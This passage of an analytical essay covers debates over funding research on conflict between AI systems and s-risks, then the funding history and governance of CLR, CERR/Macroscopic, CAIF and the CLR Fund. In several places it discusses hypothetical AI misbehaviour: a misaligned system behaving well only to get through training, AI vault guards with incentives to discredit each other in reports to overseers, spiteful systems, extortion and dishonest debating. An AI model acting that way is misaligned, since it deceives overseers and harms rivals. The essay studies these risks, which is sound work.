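Shah objected that thinking s-risks worse than extinction is not enough to put this research first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that an indifferent AI system wipes out humanity and a 0.1 per cent chance that a conflict leads to an s-risk. Someone who considers the s-risk ten times as bad as extinction would still expect ten times as much harm from extinction. The expected harms are equal only if the s-risk is 100 times as bad. Shah also thought that technical research could do more about indifference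 than about conflict. If a year's work removed twice as large a share of the extinction risk, the s-risk would have to be 200 times as bad for work on conflict to prevent as much expected harm.

A commenter replied that part of the agenda also helps with indifferent AI. Many alignment methods depend on human supervision. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner. Knowing when people come to believe that an AI system will keep its commitments would be useful whatever one thinks about s-risks. Shah still considered this work much less valuable than the alternatives.

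A project that Shah summarised in the same issue of the newsletter offers some support for his view. Beth Barnes and colleagues tried out debate with human players and found that a dishonest player could use an ambiguous word in one sense to defend one claim and in another sense to defend the next. They solved this by letting each player question an earlier version of the opponent and quote the answers, which made it hard to go back on a claim. So alignment researchers did need a way to hold debaters to their claims, but they found one through ordinary alignment work. Holding someone to a claim is easier than judging whether they will carry out a threat.

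Shah was more positive about cooperative AI when he reviewed the *Nature* comment for the Alignment Newsletter in 2021. He agreed that AI systems with better cooperative skills should be less likely to get into conflicts, bargaining failures and commitment races. But he was most hopeful about AI that helps others cooperate, which could reduce the danger from pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Work on that kind of AI is very different from studying how one AI system might extort another.

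His objection would be weaker if alignment research ran short of useful projects, or if the people supervising AI systems often gave in to the systems' threats and promises. It would be stronger if AI systems that faced no rival kept disregarding what people wanted, while alignment researchers were making progress on that problem.

### Whether AI systems will learn to settle by themselves

Conflict research would also be a poor investment if AI systems will become excellent negotiators anyway. Allan Dafoe, the lead author of the founding papers on cooperative AI, coined the term "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. There are good reasons to take the hypothesis seriously. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*,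 suggests that such systems could let each other inspect copies of themselves, or build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, neither of which human negotiators can do.

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) argued that technical research on conflict is worthwhile only if AI systems would sometimes fight even though fighting destroys things of value, and only if alignment research would leave something for conflict researchers to do. They identified two ways each condition could hold.

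One reason AI systems might fight is that at least one of them does not mind fighting. A purely spiteful system wants its rival to do badly, and an unforgiving one would rather punish its rival forever than accept a settlement it dislikes. Clifton considers such extremes unlikely, but milder spite also makes peace harder. Suppose two systems dispute a prize worth 100, and each expects to come out of a war with 30. Both would accept any division that gives each of them at least 30. But if each also counts every unit its rival gets as half a unit lost, war is worth 15 to each, and neither will accept a share below about 43. If each counts every unit its rival gets as a full unit lost, both will accept only an equal split.

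Training could produce spite by accident. If developers repeatedly keep whichever system scores best against its opponents, a system can do well by lowering the others' scores, even if doing so lowers its own somewhat.

The other possibility is that both systems would prefer a settlement but are not capable enough to reach one. Clifton gives three reasons this might happen despite the inspections and joint successors. Building a more transparent successor may take time, and a system that stops to do it may fall dangerously behind. Early systems may be able to start a war before they can examine a rival's workings. And some facts about a rival may remain too complicated to verify, particularly if the only way to learn how hard it would fight is to run computationally demanding simulations of it.

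Even perfectly open and credible systems could make incompatible demands, like the two that added up to 120 per cent, because a system sometimes has to commit before it has information about the others' commitments. Backup plans, such as agreeing in advance to a second round of bargaining if the first demands clash, would reduce the danger.

These reasons apply mostly to the period when powerful AI systems are new, so Dafoe's hypothesis could be right about mature systems even if that earlier period is dangerous.

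The second half of the argument is that a funder could pay for alignment research instead if an aligned system would never start a conflict its owners would regret and nothing could be done about a misaligned one. Clifton and colleagues think that an aligned system could still enter a conflict its owners would not want on reflection. It might adopt a design that cannot make trustworthy agreements, or gradually and unintentionally distort its owners' preferences. A catastrophe might also leave the owners unable to correct a system that had misunderstood them.

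An obvious response is to leave the conflict research to aligned AI assistants, which could later do it much faster. Clifton and colleagues accept that this should change what people study now. They recommend postponing questions that can wait and concentrating on how to use the assistants safely, so that nobody makes a disastrous commitment before the research is done. This is a large concession, since much of bargaining theory could presumably wait.

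Conflict research could also help even if alignment fails. Teaching a misaligned system careful bargaining is hard, because the system may behave well only to get through training. But developers might be able to influence its general character before it starts doing that. Clifton and colleagues imagine two AI systems that guard vaults and report to human overseers. If the overseers always keep whichever system they approve of more, each has a reason to make the other look bad. Developers can remove that incentive if they stop rewarding the systems competitively, even if they can't tell whether the systems report honestly or what goals they will end up with. For people who fear s-risks, this may be the most important case, because the research could replace an outcome worse than extinction with one that is still terrible but less bad.

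Clifton and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions show only that conflict research could make a difference. How much difference depends on how likely the various conflicts are and how well the proposed remedies work, and the conditions establish neither. They also don't rule out that alignment research is the better way to reduce AI conflict.

Experiments could help show whether AI systems can be left to work out bargaining problems themselves. The case for doing so would be stronger if more capable systems reached settlements more reliably, even when each had secrets and could gain by bluffing. It would be weaker if systems learned to seriously damage rivals well before they could verify one another's promises, or if competitive training made them spiteful in ways that later training did not remove.

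### Research that could help extortionists

Successful research could also cause problems, as Clifton and CAIF have both warned. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Dafoe and co-authors, acknowledges that some abilities that help agents cooperate are closely related to those that help them coerce, and that it may be hard for a system to learn one without the other.

Making threats more credible can also increase harm, even if perfect credibility and openness would eliminate it. Clifton makes this point in general terms, and his earlier threat game gives an example. Suppose half of all targets never give in, and the other half give in only if they expect refusal to be punished more than half the time. If threateners carry out 40 per cent of the threats that targets refuse, nobody gives in and threats are pointless. If they carry out 60 per cent, half the targets give in. Threateners then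 gain by threatening everyone, and three in ten threats end in harm. The harm stops if threateners can also tell which targets will never give in, because they then leave those targets alone. A researcher who made commitments more credible without improving openness could therefore leave everyone worse off.

The best reply is that studying an ability is different from improving it. Measuring how readily an AI system carries out threats, for example, does not make it better at threatening. Someone who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has argued that AI developers are already producing these skills for other reasons, and that cooperative AI researchers should mainly find out what the skills do and encourage the beneficial ones. CAIF funds research on measuring such abilities in leading AI systems, on how they arise, and on how far the beneficial ones can be developed separately.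 Clifton and Martin gave a seminar on measuring this kind of progress as part of CAIF's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022).

The distinction is useful but imperfect. Developers can train a system to do well on any published test, so a good test of bargaining skill may become a way to produce that skill. Even safe Pareto improvements, which should leave every party at least as well off, might backfire if people promoted them carelessly. If CAIF is still funding research on whether beneficial skills can advance separately, a funder should not assume that they can.

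The objection applies most to work on credible commitment. It applies much less to finding and removing the training conditions that make AI systems spiteful, because that work gives an extortionist almost nothing to use. CLR's later turn towards the character, or "persona", of AI systems is therefore easier to defend against this objection than a general effort to make AI systems better at committing themselves.

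Researchers could test the objection by training AI systems to reach better agreements and then measuring whether the systems had also become better at deception and extortion. The case for caution would be strong if these skills always improved together. It would be weaker if some training improved agreements alone, or if companies were building the dangerous skills so quickly that a few researchers made no noticeable difference.

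### Other causes of extreme suffering

A donor can fully agree with CLR about how bad suffering is and still prefer to fund work on something other than conflict. CLR said in its preface that it supported other work too, including efforts to reduce hatred and sadism and to promote concern for digital minds.

In 2020, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann made the case for working on malevolence in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They pointed out that dictators with sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic traits contributed to some of the worst catastrophes in history, and argued that such people could do far more damage with advanced technology. One of their proposals was to develop cheat-proof tests for these traits so that institutions could screen candidates for powerful positions. Baumann also co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, which researches s-risks more broadly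 and is interested in general remedies such as wider moral concern and better politics.

Some suffering may also arise without malice or conflict. In the discussion of Shah's opinion, a commenter imagined an intergalactic civilisation that used 0.01 per cent of its resources to run simulations of nature or extremely realistic video games whose characters could suffer. That could produce more suffering than exists on Earth now. It might also be comparatively easy to prevent, because a small group that cared intensely about the characters might persuade a society with only a mild interest in the games.

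DiGiovanni replies that preventing the worst outcomes looks more promising than trying to remove all suffering from typical futures, because some futures could be far worse than typical. Conflict is a natural place to look for those outcomes, since a threatener chooses the harm that its target most wants to avoid. Unlike a game designer, however, a sadist also has a reason to make suffering as bad as possible, so this reply is weaker against Althaus and Baumann than against someone who worries about accidents.

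One reply is that the problems of conflict and malice overlap considerably. A cruel ruler is likely to threaten rivals, and research on how to respond to threats is useful whether the threatener is greedy or sadistic. The research on spite could reduce both conflict and malice in AI systems. But a sadist who has defeated every rival has nobody left to bargain with, so better bargaining would not help the victims. Only work that kept such a person or AI system from gaining power would help them.

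In its 2022 review, the Center on Long-Term Risk planned to have some of its researchers spend part of 2023 comparing AI conflict with other priorities. Baumann, an advocate of work on malevolence, sat on the charity's board at the time.

A reliable test for malevolent traits would strengthen the case for moving money to work on malevolence, especially if institutions were willing to use it. Evidence that AI systems learn cruelty in training and keep it when they have nothing to gain would too. But donors would have more reason to keep funding research on conflict if ordinary commercial AI agents began to extort one another simply because they gained from it.

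## Where the money came from and who decided how to spend it

In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which then ran CLR's work, held the first application round of its grant fund for outside researchers, now the CLR Fund. The fund made six grants totalling $221,306. Another $600,000 remained unspent, partly because EAF had not managed to hire someone to investigate grants. In *Effective Altruism Foundation Plans for 2020*, EAF advised donors interested in the fund to support EAF itself instead, because the fund could use only a limited amount.

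EAF budgeted $994,000 for 2020, enough for the equivalent of 7.4 full-time employees. It had secured $1 million over two years from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving. Each year's share of the grant equalled about half of EAF's 2020 budget.

### CERR's commitments and its wealth

CERR, the 2019 foundation now called Macroscopic Ventures, soon made much larger grants. In May 2021 it committed $15 million to set up the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). In a statement on CAIF's launch page, CERR described its aim as improving the quality of life of future generations and did not mention s-risks. It also gave Carnegie Mellon University $3 million for FOCAL. CAIF added $500,000, which it announced as its first major grant. CAIF had started with CERR's money, so FOCAL's two funders were hardly independent of each other.

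On paper, CERR could easily afford these sums. Volunteers who edit a wiki on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), put CERR's wealth at about $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in May 2021, $550 million that September and $200 million by July 2022. Most of the $550 million was in assets that CERR could not quickly sell. These figures are unaudited, but swings of this size would be normal for a foundation with most of its wealth in cryptocurrency.

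The best available account of where the money came from is a *Wall Street Journal* report, which the American Bankruptcy Institute summarised. Ruairi Donnelly, a co-founder of CERR, was one of the first employees of Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm. He became chief of staff at Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, when it launched in 2019. FTX let early employees buy its digital token, FTT, for 5 cents each, weeks before public trading opened at $1. At Donnelly's request, FTX paid $562,000 of his salary in FTT, about 11.2 million tokens, and sent them to CERR.

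The *Journal* cited the foundation's financial statements for the transfer. According to the trade news site CryptoPotato, it relied on people familiar with the matter for the larger claim that most of the foundation's wealth came from these tokens. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec's charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* put the foundation's gain at $150 million, $30 million of which was stuck at FTX after the exchange went bankrupt. The tokens would have been worth only about $11 million at the opening price of $1, so most of that gain must have come from later price rises or from investing the proceeds.

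FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, so it matters whose money this was. Donnelly's lawyer told the *Journal* that the tokens were unpaid wages and had never been FTX's funds. He added that nobody had accused his client of misconduct, according to *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, a notice from his firm, Mintz. The lawyer was speaking for his client, but his account fits the salary arrangement that the *Journal* described.

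If the *Journal* is right, most of the money for this field came from Donnelly's early stake in a single token. Donnelly could have given the tokens to any cause, and it is hard to think of another donor who would have put $18 million into cooperative AI in 2021. The motive for the donation therefore probably made a large difference to the size of the early funding.

CERR also invested in Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Anthropic named CERR as an investor in its first large funding round, in 2021, and in its second, which Bankman-Fried led. In *Macroscopic Ventures*, a profile on the charity jobs site Idealist, Macroscopic now says it puts up to $100 million a year into grants and investments. A foundation with $200 million could not keep that up for long, so Macroscopic's wealth has probably grown since 2022. Its stake in Anthropic is one likely reason, but the size of that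 stake is not established.

Macroscopic gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, according to *Macroscopic Ventures*, a page on the EA Forum's volunteer wiki. That total covers all its causes, which include conflict, the welfare of AI systems, and the misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, so not all of it was for research on AI bargaining.

### CLR's budgets and the shortfall

At the end of 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) moved its operations from EAF to an independent British charity. EAF stopped operating in 2025. CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* gives a budget of 236,000 Swiss francs a month for 2022, or about $3.1 million for the year, roughly three times EAF's budget for 2020. The staff had nearly doubled, to about fourteen full-time equivalents, and salaries were higher in London than they had been in Berlin.

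| Budget or grant | Amount |
|---|---|
| EAF Fund, six grants, 2019 | $221,306 |
| EAF's budget, 2020 | $994,000 |
| CERR's commitment to FOCAL, 2021 | $3 million |
| CLR's budget, 2022 | about $3.1 million |
| CERR's commitment to CAIF, 2021 | $15 million |
| Macroscopic's grants for all causes, 2025 | about $30 million |

CERR's two commitments in 2021 to research on cooperation at other institutions were together worth almost six times CLR's 2022 budget. By that measure, people worried about s-risks had committed far more money to this outside research than to a year of research at their own organisation.

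Although legally independent, CLR still depended on its main supporter, CERR. CLR had enough reserves for about nine months and warned in the same review that it might struggle to keep operating at that level without CERR. A year later, short of money, it cut its planned 2023 budget by 30 per cent and its staff took voluntary pay cuts, which together stretched its reserves to six months. It asked donors for at least $750,000 to fund three more months while it sought a grant from a large institution. It needed $2.17 million to extend its reserves to twelve months and reverse some of the cuts.

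CLR attributed the shortfall to recent events without saying which. FTX had gone bankrupt weeks earlier while holding some of the foundation's money, which probably contributed. The fall in the foundation's wealth during the first half of 2022 may have contributed too.

CLR's *Transparency* lists other institutional supporters: Macroscopic, Open Philanthropy, Community Foundation Ireland and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It gives no amounts. The $1 million grant that Open Philanthropy published in 2019 went to EAF, before CLR was a separate charity.

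### Who advised whom

CLR began advising CERR on grants in 2021. CERR based its commitments to CAIF and FOCAL, and its investment in Anthropic, partly on CLR's recommendations. Three CLR staff members then formed a team to set up CAIF, and a CLR research fellow joined them.

CLR was satisfied with the size and rigour of its recommendations, but not with its failure to compare causes and possible projects systematically. Its staff usually investigated opportunities "that we learned about through our existing network". So CAIF and FOCAL were not chosen through a broad search for the best way to reduce s-risks, and CERR might have made different grants if CLR's staff had known different people.

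The boards also had members in common. CLR's reviews of 2021 and 2022 list Donnelly, whose tokens had apparently made CERR rich, as chair of its board, and CAIF named him as one of its first trustees. An unofficial copy of Swiss company records, OnlineInfo.ch's *Macroscopic Ventures*, lists him as president of the foundation's board, David Althaus as vice-president and Jonas Vollmer as a board member. Althaus sat on CLR's board until December 2021, when Vollmer replaced him. The company records don't date their entries, so they don't show which posts anyone held at the same time.

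In December 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) listed five trustees of the new British charity, including Stefan Torges, a member of its staff, but not Donnelly. This is slightly puzzling, but the move from Switzerland may explain it if the legal trustees and the working board differed for a time.

The CLR Fund, which makes much smaller grants, had its own managers. Torges, Emery Cooper, Tobias Baumann and Chi Nguyen joined them in 2021. Cooper did research at CLR, and Baumann and Nguyen sat on its board.

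A charity that advises its main funder, under a chair who helped found that funder, has a conflict of interest. Usually, the people concerned declare the conflict and step aside from the decision. CLR's review of 2021 described the board's role (choosing the leadership, settling serious disputes and giving advice) but mentioned no rule requiring this, though one may have existed. CLR acknowledged that it lacked systematic evaluation of its research, especially by outside peers, and that it had planned to fix this in 2021 but did not have the capacity. It also planned a full review of its policies for 2022 but did not carry it out.

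None of this is evidence that anyone misused money. Donors often sit on the boards of charities they support, and few people in 2021 knew enough about AI conflict to advise on it. The large grants that CLR recommended also went to other institutions. But CERR's support is weak evidence of the quality of CLR's ideas, because people who already shared those ideas helped choose the grants. A university's willingness to host a lab, or a later grant from a funder outside this group, is better evidence that the research appeals to others.

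### The communication guidelines

Open Philanthropy, an outside funder, gave the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) $1 million, though it said in its grant notice, *Effective Altruism Foundation* (2019), that it felt ambivalent about EAF's work to date. It shared the aim of preventing suffering but thought that speculative, suffering-focused work could be counterproductive if people communicated about it carelessly. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to emphasise goals that people with different values share.

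Nick Beckstead, a philosopher and Open Philanthropy's programme officer for effective altruism, was one of the two people who investigated the grant. That year he and EAF's managers also developed a pair of guidelines for writing about the far future.

EAF's half, *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019), dealt with the fear that someone might try to bring about human extinction if they held three beliefs together: that the future will contain more bad than good, that they should act on their own calculations whatever others think, and that they should follow their ideas through literally. EAF already discouraged acting alone in this way, and it regarded taking ideas seriously as a core part of effective altruism, so it wanted its allies to promote the first belief less.

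EAF recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without discussing whether the future would be bad overall. Authors who wanted to discuss that question should include the best arguments against their own view. They could also circulate riskier texts privately. The advice covered writing from personal blogs to scholarly publications. EAF asked authors to choose honesty wherever it conflicted with cooperation.

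The other half was addressed to people whose main concern was extinction. In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) urged them to acknowledge that a future in which humanity survives could still contain great suffering, for instance because of conflict between AI systems, and to mention ways of preventing such harm where the audience might be receptive. 80,000 Hours, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy endorsed the text, as did the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord.

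Knutsson (2019) objected to the arrangement. He had worked as a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, EAF's research arm, and was by then a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University. On 18 July 2019, in the same month as the grant, Torges sent him both documents, which were not public. Knutsson complained that a grantmaker with a hopeful view of the far future had helped to shape advice that discouraged people from defending the opposite view. The advice suggested citing Beckstead's own dissertation. According to Knutsson, someone at EAF essentially told him that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. He understood them to be binding on anyone EAF employed or funded.

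Knutsson gave an example from his own work. A journal had accepted his paper on whether certain moral theories imply that it would be right to destroy the world, and Torges asked if he had considered changing its title or abstract. Knutsson refused, and Torges did not press him. Knutsson also asked the institute to remove him from its website.

Knutsson's most serious suspicion was that Open Philanthropy had paid partly for silence. He gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. When he asked Open Philanthropy whether it had attached such a condition, it replied that it had nothing to add to the grant notice. Torges told Knutsson that he could not share further information.

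That December, EAF published both sets of guidelines and conceded that it should have done so sooner and consulted people more systematically, but it defended the content. A commenter argued that the bargain was lopsided because only the suffering-focused side had to weaken its own case. EAF's representative replied that both texts asked for balance and that balanced arguments would persuade more people. The commenter had a point, since Beckstead's side only had to mention dangers that most people would already consider terrible, whereas EAF's side had to play down a belief that some of its members held.

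The grant and the guidelines were closely connected, though no published document shows that the grant depended on the guidelines. In the guidelines, EAF listed better access to large donors among the benefits it expected. In its review of 2019, it gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example of the interest from major funders that EAF hoped the guidelines would bring. This evidence suggests that the money and the guidelines were parts of one effort to bring the two groups closer together. CLR later extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022, after talking to Open Philanthropy's staff.

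The arrangement suited research on AI conflict, because a researcher with a grant from EAF could write about threats and commitments without discussing whether the future would be worth having. Philosophers who wanted to argue that it would not be worth having had more reason to look for money elsewhere. EAF had already shifted from public moral advocacy towards research on reducing s-risks, partly because of outside feedback, though it said it considered the research more pressing anyway.

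## Who was recruited, and by what kinds of grant

The Center on Long-Term Risk's CLR Fund mostly pays individuals, while Macroscopic's largest grants went to institutions, so the CLR Fund's grants give a better idea of whom these funders wanted to bring into research on AI conflict. The *CLR Fund* lists 46 grants from September 2018 to March 2026, worth about $1.6 million in total. FOCAL alone received more than twice that amount from CERR and CAIF.

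### What the CLR Fund paid for

CLR sorts the grants into four kinds, including teaching buy-outs, which free academics from classes to do research, and career support, which covers things like travel or time to plan a next step. The totals here count a grant once if CLR lists it once, even if the fund extended it or paid it in instalments. They convert pounds at $1.25 and euros at $1.10.

| Kind of grant | Number | Total | Share of the money |
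|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 25 | $777,000 | 48% |
| Study | 12 | $691,000 | 42% |
| Teaching buy-outs | 4 | $134,000 | 8% |
| Career support | 5 | $30,000 | 2% |

Game theory, decision theory and multi-agent work, which deals with AI systems that have to interact, received 16 grants worth about $945,000, or 58 per cent of the total. Eight grants worth $166,000 supported work on animals, digital minds and ethics. Seven worth $194,000 went to other work on AI, including governance and how soon advanced AI will arrive. The other 15, worth $328,000, paid for general degrees, career support and a few unrelated projects. These figures classify each grant by the purpose CLR gives for it, and each degree by the research the managers expected from it.

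Some cases are borderline. Sylvester Kollin's master's degree in the philosophy of science may have involved decision theory, and Lukas Holter Melgaard summarised infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under deep uncertainty. Counting both would raise the share from 58 to 62 per cent.

| Recipient | First paid | Amount | Kind | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2018 | $27,450 | Buy-out | Acausal interactions between AI systems |
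| Arif Ahmed | 2019 | $81,503 | Buy-out | Evidential decision theory |
| Miles Tidmarsh and three others | 2019 | $20,000 | Research | Models of cooperation in technology races |
| Johannes Treutlein | 2020 | $144,579 | Study | Multi-agent learning |
| Anthony DiGiovanni | 2020 | $83,343 | Study | Statistics and multi-agent learning |
| Nisan Stiennon | 2021 | $81,000 | Research | What it means for agents to cooperate |
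| Samuel Martin (two grants) | 2021 and 2023 | $78,165 and £26,000 | Research | How multi-agent AI could lead to catastrophe |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 2021 | $100,000 | Study | Game theory and cooperative AI |
| Michael Wellman's group | 2021 | $251,060 | Research | AI systems that bargain |
| Sylvester Kollin | 2023 | £3,000 | Research | Decision theory |
| Nathaniel Sauerberg | 2023 | $15,277 | Buy-out | Safe Pareto improvements |
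| Paul Rapoport | 2023 | $9,000 | Research | Infra-Bayesian agents in population games |
| Sung En Chiang | 2024 | £2,000 | Research | Cheating in safe Pareto improvements |
| Julia Karbing | 2024 | £10,355 | Study | Machine learning and multi-agent safety |
| Tim Parker | 2026 | £1,200 | Research | Acausal interactions between AI systems |

Grants that began before 2022 account for 92 per cent of the money in this table. From the start of 2025 to March 2026, the fund made only three grants on any subject, worth less than $8,000 in total.

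The list may be incomplete. In an earlier version of the page, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported eight grants in 2023 totalling $132,500, but it now dates only five to that year, possibly because it paid some of them later. Grants this small would hardly change the overall picture.

Some early grants had little to do with AI conflict. In 2019 the fund gave $39,200 to the Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that studies wild animal welfare. The managers did not think this work served their main priorities, though they hoped it might increase concern about suffering. They approved the grant partly because the fund had so much money available.

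### Commitment and skill

CLR has published its managers' reasons for the 20 grants that began before 2022, but not for any later grants. These explanations are short, and the managers knew that donors would read them, so they are only a rough guide to how the managers decided on each grant.

The largest grant went to an established academic, Michael Wellman, who headed the University of Michigan's computer science division. In October 2021 the fund gave the university $251,060 for two years of research under him. Wellman works on empirical game-theoretic analysis, in which researchers simulate strategies against one another and use the results to fill in a game's payoff table. He proposed to extend the method and apply it to AI systems that bargain. The money would cover some of his own time, a graduate student, part of a senior scientist's time, and expenses such as travel and computing.

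The managers cited Wellman's ties with AI safety organisations as evidence that he took the dangers of advanced AI seriously, but did not claim that he prioritised s-risks. They hoped his papers would interest machine learning researchers in bargaining and that others would use his tools. They disagreed about the merit of this line of research but concluded, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, that "it's a bet worth taking". The fund could make this grant, its largest, without unanimous support because a simple majority decides each grant.

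Ahmed, a philosopher at Cambridge, had already written a book on evidential decision theory. His $81,503 grant paid for a year without teaching to do more research and write another book. The managers wanted academic philosophers to pay more attention to alternatives to causal decision theory, since much of the work on them had been done outside universities. They were unsure whether his research would ever apply to AI safety, but they also wanted experience making academic grants. The following year Ahmed published two articles on evidential decision theory in the journal *Mind*, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*.

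Kokotajlo was a doctoral student in philosophy at the University of North Carolina when the fund gave him $27,450 in 2018. The grant doubled the hours he could spend on research. The fund's managers cited his earlier work, his proposals, and the fact that very few scholars had studied acausal interactions. In 2019 he wrote a widely cited post on commitment races.

Stiennon's $81,000 grant let him spend a year on theory instead of working in industry. He planned to prove theorems about what it means for two agents to cooperate when each can read the other's program. The managers relied on his CV, a reference and a conversation with a CLR staff member. They were unsure whether his methods were ideal, but his links to the AI safety community reassured them about his motives.

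The fund gave Treutlein $144,579, mostly for a master's degree in computer science at the University of Toronto, although he did not plan to make s-risks the main focus of his career. He knew CLR's concerns well from working there. He had left a successful career in music for mathematics and machine learning, and the managers praised his altruism, his academic record and his research on decision theory. His plan to study multi-agent learning came from Clifton's agenda, and the managers hoped he would contribute occasionally to their priorities afterwards.

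The managers cited both skill and commitment as reasons for funding Oesterheld and DiGiovanni. Oesterheld was a doctoral student at Duke University, about to move to the new lab at Carnegie Mellon. His $100,000 was meant to free up time for research and let him visit collaborators more often. The managers described him as a capable researcher with a solid publication record who was committed to CLR's mission. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team*, he had worked at CLR from 2016 to 2018. The managers did not mention this in their published reasons.

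DiGiovanni, then a doctoral student in statistics at the University of Michigan, received $83,343 over three semesters so that he would not have to work as a teaching assistant. He estimated that the first payment, of $36,081, would free about 15 hours a week for 15 weeks. That is roughly $160 per hour freed, mainly because the grant also covered his tuition. A semester's research alone would hardly justify that cost, but the managers also expected him to make important contributions later.

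Sauerberg's grant is one of those without a published explanation. He was a CLR summer research fellow in 2022, and the following year the fund paid $15,277 towards a break from teaching, which he used to study safe Pareto improvements that agents could achieve through cryptographic commitments.

The fund's managers gave commitment the most weight when paying for career development. In 2021 the fund gave $7,000 to a student for help with university applications and $7,200 to an anonymous recipient for time to reflect on career plans. It also gave Timothy Chan $6,393 to spend four months in Beijing alongside people working on global priorities. In each case the managers emphasised commitment to CLR's mission or to reducing s-risks and did not mention a research record. Chan later received $85,144 for a master's degree in computer science and £9,000 for research on AI models. His three grants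 totalled about $103,000, slightly more than Oesterheld's.

The managers cited commitment to CLR's mission, or to reducing suffering, as a reason for nine of the 20 grants. Only two of those, Oesterheld's and DiGiovanni's, were among the nine grants for game theory, decision theory and multi-agent work that the managers explained. For Wellman, Stiennon and Martin, a more general concern about AI was enough. The managers did not discuss Ahmed's or Kokotajlo's motives. Concern about suffering therefore strongly influenced which subjects the fund supported, but the researchers did not have to share it.

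The Tidmarsh grant was less typical. The group asked for $75,000 to extend an existing model of races to build powerful technology. One reviewer tentatively advised against it, and another doubted that the method suited AI races. The managers offered $20,000, partly as an investment in the applicants' careers. One member had impressed them with his long commitment to effective altruism and his efforts to understand the literature on s-risks, which probably helped the application, given the doubts about its research plan.

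Many recipients also came from the managers' own circle. Treutlein, Oesterheld and two other former staff members, Tobias Pulver and Kaj Sotala, received about $360,000, or 31 per cent of the money in the 20 grants. For Treutlein and Pulver, the managers disclosed that two of the three decision-makers had worked with the applicant. They argued that grants within their network were especially cost-effective, presumably because they already knew the applicants well. Funding people they know reduces the investigation needed, but it also makes the fund less likely to find people with the right skills who have never met anyone at CLR.

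### Workshops, fellowships and jobs

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) held three workshops in 2019 to reach more people, according to its *Our plans for 2020* (2019). A two-day workshop in Berlin was for junior researchers, and a longer one near London included more experienced people. The third, in the San Francisco Bay Area, had 21 researchers from organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. These researchers estimated that attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, though people who choose to attend a workshop are likely to view it favourably.

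Adrian Hutter, who worked at Google in Zurich, wrote a paper on how AI systems learn to play games when they can inspect each other's inner workings. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) credits conversations at one of the workshops with inspiring it. CLR's contribution was a few days of discussion rather than a salary or funding for a degree.

From 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) put more effort into a summer research fellowship. In the first year, 67 people applied, and all 11 who received offers accepted. CLR lists 65 fellows from 2020 to 2026. At least 12 of them have also received CLR Fund grants, some before their fellowships.

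The fellowship quickly became the main way the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) hired people. Of the six people it hired for its research team in 2020, four (Emery Cooper, Alex Lyzhov, Julian Stastny and Jia Yuan Loke) had been fellows that year, and a fifth, Kokotajlo, had been a grantee. CLR reported that three fellows from 2021 also took permanent jobs there.

Not all fellows came because of s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) invites people with research experience and overlapping interests to its *Summer Research Fellowship* even if they do not strongly prioritise s-risks. Lewis Hammond, a fellow in 2021, said the fellowship let him explore topics he would not have had time for during his doctorate. He then joined the team setting up CAIF and became the first author of its 2025 report on multi-agent risks. The name of the second author, Alan Chan, appears on CLR's list of fellows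 for 2022. CLR therefore had more influence on the report, which makes the ordinary safety case, than the authors' affiliations suggest.

Several of the early recruits still work on AI conflict. DiGiovanni now leads CLR's research on safe Pareto improvements. Oesterheld is a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon and assistant director of FOCAL, and he mentors CLR's fellows. Cooper was a fellow and then lead researcher at CLR before moving to FOCAL, and has continued to help manage the CLR Fund. CLR first hired Clifton part-time while he was studying for a doctorate in statistics, and he ran the organisation until January 2025.

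Others moved into more general AI safety work. Kokotajlo left for OpenAI in early 2022 and now mostly forecasts the future of AI, though he still collaborates with CLR colleagues on commitment races. Hjalmar Wijk, a fellow in 2022, went to ARC, an alignment organisation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) described the fellowship to donors as a springboard to groups such as ARC and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Donors who care about AI safety in general may count such moves as successes, though some of them are losses for research on bargaining.

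CLR has also changed the kind of researcher it looks for. By 2025 it was advertising its fellowship as "s-risk motivated empirical AI safety research" (*Summer Research Fellowship 2025*). Much of its experimental work that year concerned how language models acquire malicious personas (*Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*). Most of its six current researchers trained in physics, mathematics or computing, and four do experimental work. A new researcher is therefore more likely to study how training affects an AI system's character than to prove theorems about commitment.

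### FOCAL and CAIF's grantees

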